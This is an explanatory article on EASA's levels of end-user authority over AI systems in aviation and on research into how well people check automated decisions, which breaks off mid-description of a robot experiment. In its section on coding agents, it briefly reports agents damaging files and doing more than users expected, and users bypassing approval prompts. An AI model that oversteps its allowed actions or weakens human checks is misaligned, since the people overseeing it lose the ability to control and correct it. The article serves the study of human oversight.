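# Full, partial and upon-alerting authority: dividing control between human operators and AI systems

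## What do full, partial and upon-alerting authority mean?

Full, partial and upon-alerting authority are three ways of dividing control between an AI system and the person who works with it, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or the supervisor of a group of drones. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which calls this person the end user, defined the terms in Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (March 2024). The paper is guidance on the evidence EASA expects to ask developers for, and is not yet binding. The terms matter most once a system can decide and act by itself, because designers then have to settle how closely the end user monitors it and which of its decisions the end user can override (stop, replace or reverse).

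An approach to a runway in low cloud shows the difference. At its decision height, the aircraft must either continue to land or go around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away. Under full authority, the system flies the approach and chooses to land, while the pilot watches throughout, checks that choice against the instruments and the view ahead, and can go around regardless. Under partial authority, the system works more like a second pilot, deciding some things without asking, such as when to slow down or extend the flaps, and keeping the pilot informed. The pilot follows along and can override any action, but does not check every decision. Under upon-alerting authority, the system flies the approach and makes the landing decision with nobody checking. A supervisor on the ground, perhaps responsible for a dozen aircraft, turns to this one only when an alert reports a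 problem, such as a vehicle on the runway, and can then order it to go around.

Human-factors researchers use three terms to describe how these arrangements affect the person. Situation awareness is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next; EASA takes its definition from a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley. A person is out of the loop when they no longer follow a process closely enough to step in well. Workload is the share of someone's attention and time that a task demands. The pilot who vets everything would probably have the highest workload and the best situation awareness, and the ground supervisor the lowest workload and the worst awareness, but this is a prediction and not part of EASA's definitions.

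### Four functions a machine can take over

EASA's scheme starts from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. They take a four-stage account of how people process information and argue that each stage has a counterpart among the functions of a machine:

- Information acquisition is the sensing and registering of data. On the approach, this means measuring height and speed and capturing an image of the runway.
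- Information analysis covers working memory and inference, for example estimating where the aircraft will touch down.
- Decision-making is the selection of one option among several, here landing or going around.
- Action implementation is the execution of the choice, through the controls and the engines.

The three researchers let each function have its own degree of automation, from low to high. An aircraft might therefore sense and analyse almost everything automatically but leave the decision to the pilot.

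EASA kept the four functions and dropped the graded scales. In Issue 1 of the concept paper (December 2021), EASA said that it wanted a typology of how people use AI-based systems, and that its levels were not an automation scale. It borrowed the distinction between automation that supports a person in performing a function and automation that performs the function itself from HARVIS, a European research project. EASA then divided the second kind according to how much control the end user keeps.

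### The definitions and the level table

The meanings of full, partial and upon-alerting authority depend on how EASA defines authority, which is the "ability to make decisions without the need for approval from the other member", where the members are the end user and the system. Four terms describe automatic functions.

In a *directed* system, the end user has full authority. The user actively monitors the system's tasks and can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.

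The end user of a *supervised* system has partial authority. The user still actively monitors the system and can intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions and carries out some actions "in a relative independence". The user and the system maintain a shared situation awareness. EASA concedes that this term is loose, since a machine has at most a representation of the situation, but keeps it for ease of reading.

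In *safeguarded* systems, the end user has limited authority, upon alerting. The end user oversees the operation and can override the system only for selected decisions and actions, and only when safety or security requires it. After an alert, the end user may return to partial or even full authority, depending on what has happened and how the operator has planned the operation.

*Non-supervised* systems have no end user at all during the operation, so nobody can override them.

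EASA combines these terms with the four functions in a table of six levels:

| AI level | What the system does | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports information acquisition and analysis | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decision, automatic action | Full |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial |
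| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable |

Up to Level 1B, the levels in the table differ in which function the system helps with. From Level 2B upwards, the system decides and acts at every level, and only the end user's control changes. Level 2A is the transition between the two. It is also where full authority becomes a real question, because there is little doubt that a pilot has full authority over software that only sorts incoming data.

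EASA's terms differ from the more familiar descriptions of a human as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command", which appear in the European Commission's assessment list for trustworthy AI. When EASA adapted that list to aviation, it left those terms out and told applicants who use them to define them.

### Where one level ends and the next begins

In EASA's example of Level 1B, the system suggests a radio frequency and the pilot either validates or amends it. The pilot makes the decision, even if there are only two options. Level 2A begins when the system can select a course of action and carry it out. In EASA's example, the system decides at decision height to proceed with an automatic landing, but the pilot can still go around. Level 2A also includes cases in which the pilot decides and the system only executes, such as an assistant that configures the aircraft for the approach.

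This boundary is not entirely clear. In its overview of the levels, EASA says that the end user carries out every action at Level 1. In its notes on classification, however, it says that a Level 1 system may carry out actions automatically and that this does not affect the level. It therefore seems that a system that executes a choice the pilot has made could fall on either side of the boundary. EASA says that an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level.

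The example for Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. The pilot and the virtual co-pilot share tasks and goals, and they talk in ordinary language to revise their plans. According to EASA, such a system, unlike a Level 2A system, can take over some authority on decisions, share situation awareness, and readjust in real time who does what. EASA calls Level 2A cooperation, because the system helps end users reach their own goals, and Level 2B collaboration, because the system and the end user work towards a shared goal.

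At Level 2B the end user can intervene everywhere, an ability EASA calls "a strong prerequisite" for Level 2. At Level 3A the end user can override the system only where safety requires it. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends the flight of one of them after an alert. The operator does not correct the drone's course or make a better decision in its place. Many aircraft could not be overridden this way, since an airliner at cruising height, for example, has to keep flying. Elsewhere in the paper, EASA adapts a question from the Commission's list about whether a system has a "stop button" or a procedure to abort an operation safely. It changes "abort" to "override" because a stop button may not suit every system.

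In Issue 2, the distinction between Levels 3A and 3B depended only on whether an end user was present in the loop of operations, and EASA promised to refine it later.

Most systems perform many functions, so applicants need to know which to classify. EASA tells them to consider the high-level task that the end user and the system perform together, and not to divide the system into small parts. For example, a landing system must decide many times a second which parts of a camera image belong to the runway, and no one supervises those decisions or is meant to. If that function were classified alone, it might look like Level 3B, even though the pilot can check and reverse the only decision that matters operationally. If a system's high-level tasks fall under several levels, the system is classified at the highest one.

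### Whose authority, and over what

The word "full" is confusing because EASA applies it to both the end user and the AI-based system. In the level table, full authority belongs to the end user and marks the cautious end of the scale. In the overview before the table, EASA writes that the AI-based system has "full authority to make and implement decisions" at Level 3, the opposite end. The two statements are consistent because they describe different parties' authority. EASA's wording is slightly inconsistent elsewhere, though. It describes the system as having only a "high level of authority" when defining the boundary of Level 3A, which fits better with an end user who can still override some of the system's decisions. It also describes Level 2 as a whole as a partial release of authority to the system, although its table gives the end user full authority at Level 2A.

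Full and partial authority are also easy to confuse, since both allow the end user to intervene in every action. A pilot flying with the virtual co-pilot can stop it from moving the throttles, and a pilot watching an automatic landing can break it off. The difference is that the system may make some decisions without approval under partial authority, but none under full authority.

EASA's landing example fits this awkwardly, because the system decides to land and proceeds unless the pilot objects. If approval had to be explicit, the system would be deciding without it and would hold some authority of its own. A more charitable reading is that silence counts as approval when the pilot has checked the decision and had time to reject it. Under partial authority, some decisions take effect that the pilot has not checked at all. EASA does not say this explicitly, but its definitions support it.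 Its definition of a directed system includes the ability to cross-check every decision, which its definition of a supervised system omits. On this reading, a pilot who could check every decision but checks few of them has something closer to partial authority in practice, even if the system is formally under full authority.

A system's AI level is fixed at design, although the division of tasks may change during a flight. EASA contrasts its levels with automation scales, on which a system can move up or down with the phase of flight or after a failure. The AI level represents the highest capability the system offers, and EASA uses it, together with how critical the application is, to set which trustworthiness objectives the developer must meet. A Level 3A drone therefore stays at Level 3A after an alert, even if its operator takes over and has full authority over it for the next ten minutes.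 A virtual co-pilot also stays at Level 2B through a quiet cruise in which the pilot makes all the decisions. At Level 2, the set of tasks that either party may hold is fixed too, and at Level 2B only who holds which task changes in flight.

### How EASA arrived at these words

The terms have changed with each version of the concept paper, and one has changed its meaning. In Issue 1, EASA sorted automatic functions by whether a human could override them, and the table had no column for authority. It had a single Level 2 because EASA judged further subcategories unnecessary there. In the draft of Issue 2 (February 2023), EASA added the authority column to split that level into 2A and 2B. The draft described both as "overseen and overridable", so only the new column distinguished them. The final text gave each level its own term.

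| Level | Issue 1 (2021) | Draft of Issue 2 (2023) | Issue 2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | Overseen and overridable (one Level 2) | Overseen and overridable; full authority | Directed; full authority |
| 2B | No separate level | Overseen and overridable; partial authority | Supervised; partial authority |
| 3A | Overridable | Supervised; authority upon alerting | Safeguarded; limited authority, upon alerting |
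| 3B | Non-overridable | Non-supervised; not applicable | Non-supervised; not applicable |

The meaning of "supervised" changed between EASA's 2023 draft, where the end user steps in only when safety requires it, and the final text, where the end user actively monitors the system and can intervene in every action. Anyone who meets the term in an article that relies on EASA needs to know which version the article uses.

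Smaller edits also matter. The draft defined authority as the ability to make decisions "and take actions" without approval, while the final version mentions only decisions. This is more precise, because under partial authority the end user keeps some control over every action and gives up only some of the decisions. In 2021 and 2023, EASA wrote that the end user could override a Level 3A system when safety or security required it, "e.g. upon alerting". In 2024 it removed the "e.g.". The earlier wording made an alert only one possible reason to override the system; another might be a supervisor noticing something odd on a screen. Read literally, the final wording makes an alert a condition for overriding. Whether EASA intended so large a change is unclear, but it matters because an end user who may act only on an alert can do nothing about a fault that doesn't trigger one.

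The draft was also more explicit about what the end user does between alerts. It said that full control was left to the system, with no active monitoring by the end user, only "passive monitoring" that makes it possible to return to full or partial authority. Issue 2 instead says that the end user "oversees" the operation, which suggests closer attention, though it doesn't specify any more than the draft did.

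The examples, a pilot who goes around and an operator who ends one drone's flight, appear in nearly the same words in all three versions. For those cases, EASA seems to have wanted better names more than different boundaries. The substantive addition was Level 2B, for systems that share decisions with a pilot.

Issue 2 gave detailed guidance for Levels 1 and 2 only, so in 2024 upon-alerting authority had little more than a definition and an example. Proposed Issue 3 is meant to provide the missing guidance. EASA (2026) released it in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August, and described Level 3 as opening the way to operations in which the end user is "either remotely present, or not present". In a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also listed a new Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct contact with an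 end user and no link to a decision.

EASA appears to have added the new level at the bottom of the table and kept the three modes of authority, which concern systems at higher levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the opening chapters of the draft, reports that EASA has kept the sub-levels from 2A to 3B and that at Level 3A a person still safeguards the system from a distance and steps in when alerted. It also reports that the draft allows for remote oversight by a person and delegated oversight by a separate system. The summary doesn't show whether the definitions survive word for word, and the exact wording is worth checking given the effect of losing one "e.g." in 2024. EASA still listed Issue 3 as a proposal in its September paper, so the March 2024 definitions were the latest it had made final.

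## Does checking every decision work under full authority?

Under full authority, the end user can cross-check every decision. Experiments have tested whether people do check, and whether they catch the bad decisions when they do, and most of the results are discouraging.

### How a cross-check should work

Suppose a Level 2A system is about to lower an aircraft's undercarriage. It informs the pilot before it acts, because lowering the wheels adds drag and changes how the aircraft flies. The pilot checks the proposal against the speed, the height and the plan for the approach, then confirms it, vetoes it or lets it run. The system acts or holds back accordingly and shows what it has done. If the message comes too late, or the pilot can't tell what the action will do, the pilot still formally has full authority but can hardly use it.

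EASA calls this arrangement cooperation. The designers divide the tasks in advance, and the end user receives feedback on the system's decisions and actions. EASA does not require a shared picture of the situation between the end user and the system, and it does not treat communication as essential. That makes the system simpler to build, but if the system's assessment of the situation is wrong, the end user has only the feedback from which to detect the error.

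Under EASA's design objective HF-04, an AI system should be able to ask the end user to cross-check and validate a decision when procedures require it. The idea comes from the "two man rule" in cockpits and control rooms, under which a second person checks certain decisions or actions before they take effect. This reduces errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing. For Level 2A, EASA adds that feedback must come early enough for the end user to double-check or veto any decision or action. The time allowed should depend on how much information there is and how critical the action is. The system should also use a channel that is free, such as a visual message when the pilot is busy listening.

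HF-04 requires the system to ask the operator for validation only where procedures call for it. In all other cases, timely feedback and a chance to veto are enough. In EASA's undercarriage example, the crew should receive the information before the action, "for acknowledgement or not", so the system could be designed either to wait for acknowledgement or to proceed without it.

### Waiting for consent or acting unless stopped

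In a consent design, which human-factors researchers call management by consent, the system proposes an action and waits for the end user to approve it. In a veto design, which they call management by exception, the system announces the action and goes ahead unless the end user objects in time. Both leave the end user with full authority, as long as the veto design allows time to check each action.

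If the end user does nothing, a system that needs consent doesn't act, while one subject to a veto goes ahead. When a pilot is distracted, for example, the wheels stay up under a consent design but come down under a veto design. Consent is therefore safer where inaction is safe, and a veto is safer where delay is dangerous, as when an aircraft is at decision height. Consent also requires the end user to respond every time, even when the answer is almost always yes.

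It is hard to know when to use a veto. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied plans for air traffic control in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and the controller would intervene only in exceptional cases. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to act.

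Few experiments address which design makes people check more. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which participants dealt with faults in a simulated control-room task. One aid diagnosed the fault and recommended actions. Another also carried out the actions unless the participant vetoed them within a fixed time. People with the veto aid spent longer cross-checking its diagnoses and coped better when the automation failed completely. Manzey and colleagues ran their own experiment with 56 engineering students and nearly the same task. One group had an aid that acted only after the student confirmed its plan, and this group had trouble returning to manual control after a failure.

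The two experiments leave it unclear whether a deadline keeps people alert. Manzey and colleagues warn that time pressure and practice effects make the 2002 result hard to interpret, and neither experiment directly compared a consent aid with a veto aid.

### Pilots who consent to the wrong thing

A consent design assumes the person understands what they approve. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this assumption with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

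The conflicts were of two kinds, defined earlier in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot did not expect or want. The pilots often missed both kinds and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worse on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

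Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight management computers delete all the height restrictions for the descent, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the change is only to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions. Pilots often miss the deletion. According to Olson, pilots in automated cockpits check the indications that should change if the system is doing what they asked, so they have no reason to look at the ones that shouldn't. Asking pilots to confirm the new runway would not help unless the request also showed the deletion.

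Operators can look in the right place and still miss an error. Olson reports a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In another study, when the system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically, pilots were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft then climbed, they responded late or began troubleshooting an autopilot that was working correctly.

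Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), attributes poor detection to inadequate feedback and the difficulty of predicting what the system will do. Too much trust in the machine doesn't explain this well, because poor detection went with high trust in air traffic control but with low trust in the automation. If Olson is right, telling pilots to be more sceptical would achieve little.

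### People who could check but don't

Researchers use two terms for insufficient checking. Automation complacency is failing to monitor an automated process closely enough, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias is a tendency to rely on a system's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. This bias leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem the system has not pointed out, and commission errors, in which they follow advice that other information contradicts.

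*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Volunteers without pilot training steered and managed fuel by hand in a simulated flight, while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to step in when the automation occasionally missed a fault. They detected about 33% of these failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who had nothing else to do caught nearly all the failures, so the task was within their abilities, and the low detection rate came from having other work and an aid that seemed steady.

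In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka measured how an aid affects vigilance. Eighty students performed a simplified flight task with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

The aid stayed silent during six of the events. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of these, and students with one to 65%, though the average number of misses in the same report implies about 59% for the aided students. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though they thought its directives were only about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken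 over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors. Even so, the aided students did slightly better across all 100 events, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, so removing the aid would have been a poor remedy.

In a further experiment, 144 students did the task alone or in pairs. In each pair, a co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring while working through multiplication problems. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's directives and others that they must, and half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to every directive. Neither the second person, the instruction nor the prompt had a measurable effect.

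This casts some doubt on HF-04, which borrows from the two-man rule and relies on a request to verify. The comparison is not exact, though, because the participants were students, and a cockpit procedure that requires one pilot to read out a value and the other to confirm it is stricter than a general duty to watch. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which automation bias also appeared in crews of two professional pilots, but it had no lone pilots for comparison.

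In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and bias affect experts as well as novices, that practice does not cure complacency and that instructions do not prevent bias. They attributed both effects to people shifting their attention away from an automated task when other tasks compete for it. Experiments that recorded what people looked at support this. In two studies that Manzey and colleagues describe, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from an aid. Most of them had not looked at everything they needed to verify it, and only a minority of the participants who did look at everything made the error. Some people, however, look at the information and still miss that it contradicts the aid, an effect that Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing".

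### Approval habits with software agents

Coding agents have exposed a very large number of people to consent designs. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default to approve each command and file change. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

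A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people aren't reading the prompts, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. To find out whether people were reading them, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

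Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was introducing an automated check to replace the prompts. The testers also were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Low stakes could explain a low refusal rate, but they less easily explain why the rate fell during a session. The older research on attention would lead us to expect that fall.

Many users have stopped checking. By Anthropic's figures, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, the paper notes that approving a routine-looking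 request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. These users had the same problem as the pilots with the deleted height restrictions, because the prompt named the command but not its effects.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, several participants described agents that did more than expected while staying inside the allowed workspace. The study also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. An agent that learns from past approvals when to stop asking may therefore stop because people were tired or rushed.

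Experienced users seem to have moved from consent to veto on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports Anthropic's finding that these users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. This may well be a better use of their attention, but the finding doesn't show whether they catch the actions that matter.

### Clinicians checking AI advice

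In most medical studies the AI gives advice and the doctor decides, which would be Level 1B in EASA's scheme. These studies are still useful here because they measure how well professionals check a machine's output when nothing happens without their agreement.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions without help. The physicians then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

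When the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they saw no support for the assistant in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and the experiment did not assign supportive sources at random, so some of the wrong answers may simply have been more convincing. Still, the study required physicians to look at the sources for every answer, as a conscientious person would, and this check often failed when a source seemed to support the assistant.

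Other studies report much lower rates of harm. In a trial with pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found a loss of accuracy after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, found a rate of about 7%, with time pressure making the errors larger but not more frequent. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what the studies count. For example, Chanda and colleagues' 23 abandoned answers are about 3% of all 736 decisions. A hospital can use such rates to estimate how much harm to expect from a particular system, but they fall as the system improves. Measuring how well people check requires looking only at the cases where the AI was wrong.

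Even long experience gives limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

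### What helps people check

One alternative to checking every decision is to check less often and at better moments. Many coding agents can now ask users to approve or reject a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes one, Devin, that asks again when the finished code is ready. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read the plans. However, they may reject plans because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger. Approving a plan also doesn't stop an agent from later exceeding it.

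Users can instead write rules in advance about consequences such as spending money or deleting data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines this approach with people who have no software background. A permission set in advance may not fit a later situation, and the paper cites earlier work by Michael and Roesner on this weakness.

Anthropic went further and gave most of the checking to a classifier, a model that judges whether each risky action should go ahead. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with the testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic conceded that the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The change also departs from full authority, because most actions now run before the user can check them. The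 system involves the user mainly after it has blocked something, which is closer to upon-alerting authority.

A system can direct people's attention and still leave every decision to them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. All could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is probably the best evidence for better-chosen checks, but the approach depends on the light being right. A green light on a wrong answer could mislead people just as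 a seemingly supportive source could.

Another reply is to explain each decision at the right time. EASA wants developers to set the timing according to the urgency of the situation and the end user's needs. Explanations of short-term actions should mostly come beforehand, but they can wait until afterwards in a time-critical situation. This is sensible, but most evidence on explanations concerns their content, and it is not encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Explanations can persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones. The cockpit studies give more support for showing what an action will change, including changes the end user did not ask for.

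EASA also observes that an end user who trusts the system may accept less detailed explanations. If designers gave trusting users less detail for this reason, the people who are probably least inclined to check the system's decisions would also have less information for checking them than other users.

The evidence for training is stronger, as long as the training includes failures of the aid. Manzey and colleagues describe studies in which participants who had seen the aid fail during practice were more likely to verify its diagnoses later. In their own second experiment, failures affected behaviour more than a run of good performance did. Knowledge without that experience seems to do less. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output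 critically. Those who received some wrong recommendations still scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received none. This suggests the training was not enough, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, those who learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 among those with ordinary training. But they missed just as many of the events that the aid did not flag.

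## How is control divided under partial authority?

Under full authority, every decision remains the end user's, even if they check it poorly. Partial authority gives some decisions to the system, so the user and the system need a way to divide responsibilities and revise the division when circumstances change. EASA therefore treats communication as essential to collaboration, its term for Level 2B.

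### Dividing the tasks

EASA breaks the team's work down into goals, high-level tasks and tasks. In its example, the goal is to manage the flight profile, and one high-level task is to descend the aircraft. The system manages the speed using the throttle and the airbrakes, and the pilot does not interfere with the throttle. The pilot manages the attitude, which is the aircraft's angle to the horizon, and the trim, which holds that angle without constant pressure on the controls.

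The rule behind this example is that either party may hold a task, but not both at the same time. A task can be transferred later, and each party can hold several. Each task should also be "discrete and complete", which can be hard to achieve because tasks may affect each other. If the pilot lowers the nose during the descent, the aircraft speeds up, and the system has to reduce thrust or extend the airbrakes to compensate. A pilot trying to meet a height restriction and a system holding a speed limit could therefore work against each other without either touching the other's controls.

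The pilot leaves the throttles alone even though partial authority allows the end user to intervene in every action. This probably means that a pilot who wants to use the throttles should first take the task back, rather than push the levers while the system is still controlling them.

The allocation scheme is the set of tasks that may be given to either party, and the allocation pattern is who holds which task at a given moment. For a system that manages altitude, the scheme might include setting the thrust, moving the flaps and engaging the autopilot, but nothing unrelated to altitude. Under the pattern for cruise, the system might only manage speed to hold the altitude. Under the pattern for the initial climb, it might also control the flaps, the ailerons and the attitude. The scheme stays fixed throughout Level 2, and the pattern can change during the flight only at Level 2B.

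A fixed scheme limits what the system can take over, even in an emergency, but it still leaves a lot to test. If each of ten tasks could belong to either the operator or the system, there are 1,024 possible allocation patterns, and EASA expects developers to ensure that the system has the data it needs in each one.

The boundary between full and partial authority can be unclear even within a single task. EASA's concept paper includes a use case, developed with Boeing, for an automatic taxiing system that steers an aircraft along its route on the ground. The pilot approves the route and can override the system at any point, except that the system automatically reads the clearance back to the ground controller without asking the pilot. The paper acknowledges that this leaves the pilot with only partial authority, but it still places the system at Level 2A because everything else about it fits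 there. This is a sensible description of the system, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that a system belongs at the highest level it meets.

### What the system must be able to do

EASA's design objectives describe the abilities it expects of a collaborating system. The system needs its own situation representation (HF-01), which covers the environment, the aircraft and the end user's state, and lets it project what will happen in the near future. It should use this to reinforce the end user's situation awareness (HF-02). Since it can monitor far more data than a person can absorb, it has to select what is relevant to the phase of flight, the current task or a question the pilot has asked.

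The system must also support shared situation awareness (HF-03). Developers should ensure that the shared picture reflects the end user's, and the system should be able to modify its own picture when the end user asks. This makes sense if the pilot knows something the sensors have missed, such as a runway closure announced over the radio. But if the pilot is wrong, changing the system's picture to match would remove the disagreement that might have exposed the mistake.

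Other objectives provide some protection against this. In complex but normal situations, the system should be able to recognise a suboptimal strategy and propose a better one, with reasons (HF-05). EASA is concerned that people under high workload may fix on one solution and stop considering others. For example, a pilot might persist with a steep descent when a slightly longer route would make the approach easier. The system would compare the options on factors such as time, workload and distance flown. More generally, it should be able to propose alternatives and support its positions (HF-08), whether the person and the system plan together or prepare separate solutions and then compare them.

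The end user can refuse the system's proposal, and the system must be able to process the refusal and act on it. EASA doesn't specify how soon or how often the system may repeat a refused proposal. Giving up after one refusal might leave a bad plan in place, but repeating the proposal would add to the workload of a pilot who is already struggling.

When something goes wrong, the system should identify the problem, share its diagnosis and the root cause, and describe a way to resolve it and the likely consequences (HF-06). It must also be able to take the end user's arguments into account. In EASA's example, a system that issues clearances to aircraft by voice should detect when a transmitter failure stops its messages from going out. Sometimes the best resolution may be to take the system itself out of service, in which case it should tell the end user what they will lose.

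Finally, the system must be able to change the allocation pattern, accept a change to it, or both (HF-09). A pilot might hand over the radio for the rest of the flight, or ask the system to run one check while the pilot talks to a controller. According to EASA, each party needs to know how well the other understands the situation. This is demanding because the system would have to estimate what the pilot has understood, not just what the displays have shown.

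### Proxima, an imagined co-pilot

In 2024 EASA knew of no compelling Level 2 example outside research to illustrate these objectives, so a task force of its scientific committee invented one called Proxima. This virtual co-pilot would let a single pilot fly a large passenger aircraft, with teamwork comparable to that of today's crews. It illustrates what Level 2B might look like at its full potential.

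In the scenario, an aircraft is descending towards Frankfurt after a flight from Paris when the automatic flight control system fails and the autopilot disconnects. The pilot decides to continue the approach by hand, which requires constant attention. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot and, depending on what it detects, can start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or talk to air traffic control. Its tasks include entering navigation data, handling the radio, managing failures and configuring the aircraft for landing, which includes lowering the wheels.

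Proxima would adjust its support to the pilot's state. Possible inputs include cameras, eye tracking, the force of the pilot's grip on the controls, skin conductivity and brain activity. The air traffic controller is also an end user and should tell the pilot if Proxima doesn't seem to be working properly.

In this scenario the pilot flies and Proxima helps with the rest, which is a natural enough division of labour. But the use case doesn't specify when each task passes between the pilot and Proxima, or how the pilot would know that it had. Suppose Proxima detects a high workload and answers a call from the controller just as the pilot reaches for the radio. Both would then be responding to the same call, each with good reason.

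### Two parties at one control

Shared control can fail in several ways. Each party may leave a task to the other, so nobody does it. Both may act on the same control. They may also interpret the situation differently, so each acts sensibly given its own interpretation.

Tessier and Dehais (2012), of the French aerospace institutions ONERA and ISAE, treat these failures as authority conflicts in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*. They distinguish three strengths of authority over a resource such as steering. A party with access can use the resource but has to wait if the other is using it. A party with pre-emption can take it from the other. A party with a control guarantee cannot lose the resource to the other. Two parties with only access cooperate, but two with pre-emption can keep taking control from each other indefinitely, and such conflicts can lead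 to accidents even when the aircraft is airworthy.

In these terms, EASA's definition of partial authority gives the end user pre-emption over every action but leaves open whether the system may also take a task from the end user without asking.

Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, tested what happens when the operator and the robot can each take control from the other. Thirteen ISAE staff members with experience operating robots controlled a real ground robot using only the view from its camera. The robot drove itself to a search area and found a target. The operator then took over with a joystick to read the messages on the target's two sides. At that point, an experimenter triggered a simulated battery failure, and the robot started to drive back to base. Any movement of the joystick returned control to the operator until they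 released it.

The screen showed the change in three places. The battery icon turned orange with a warning message, the control mode flashed twice as it changed to "Supervised", and the mission stage changed to "Back to base". The researchers had explained these signs beforehand and told the operators to let the robot return at once if the battery was low. Each operator had also practised this situation.

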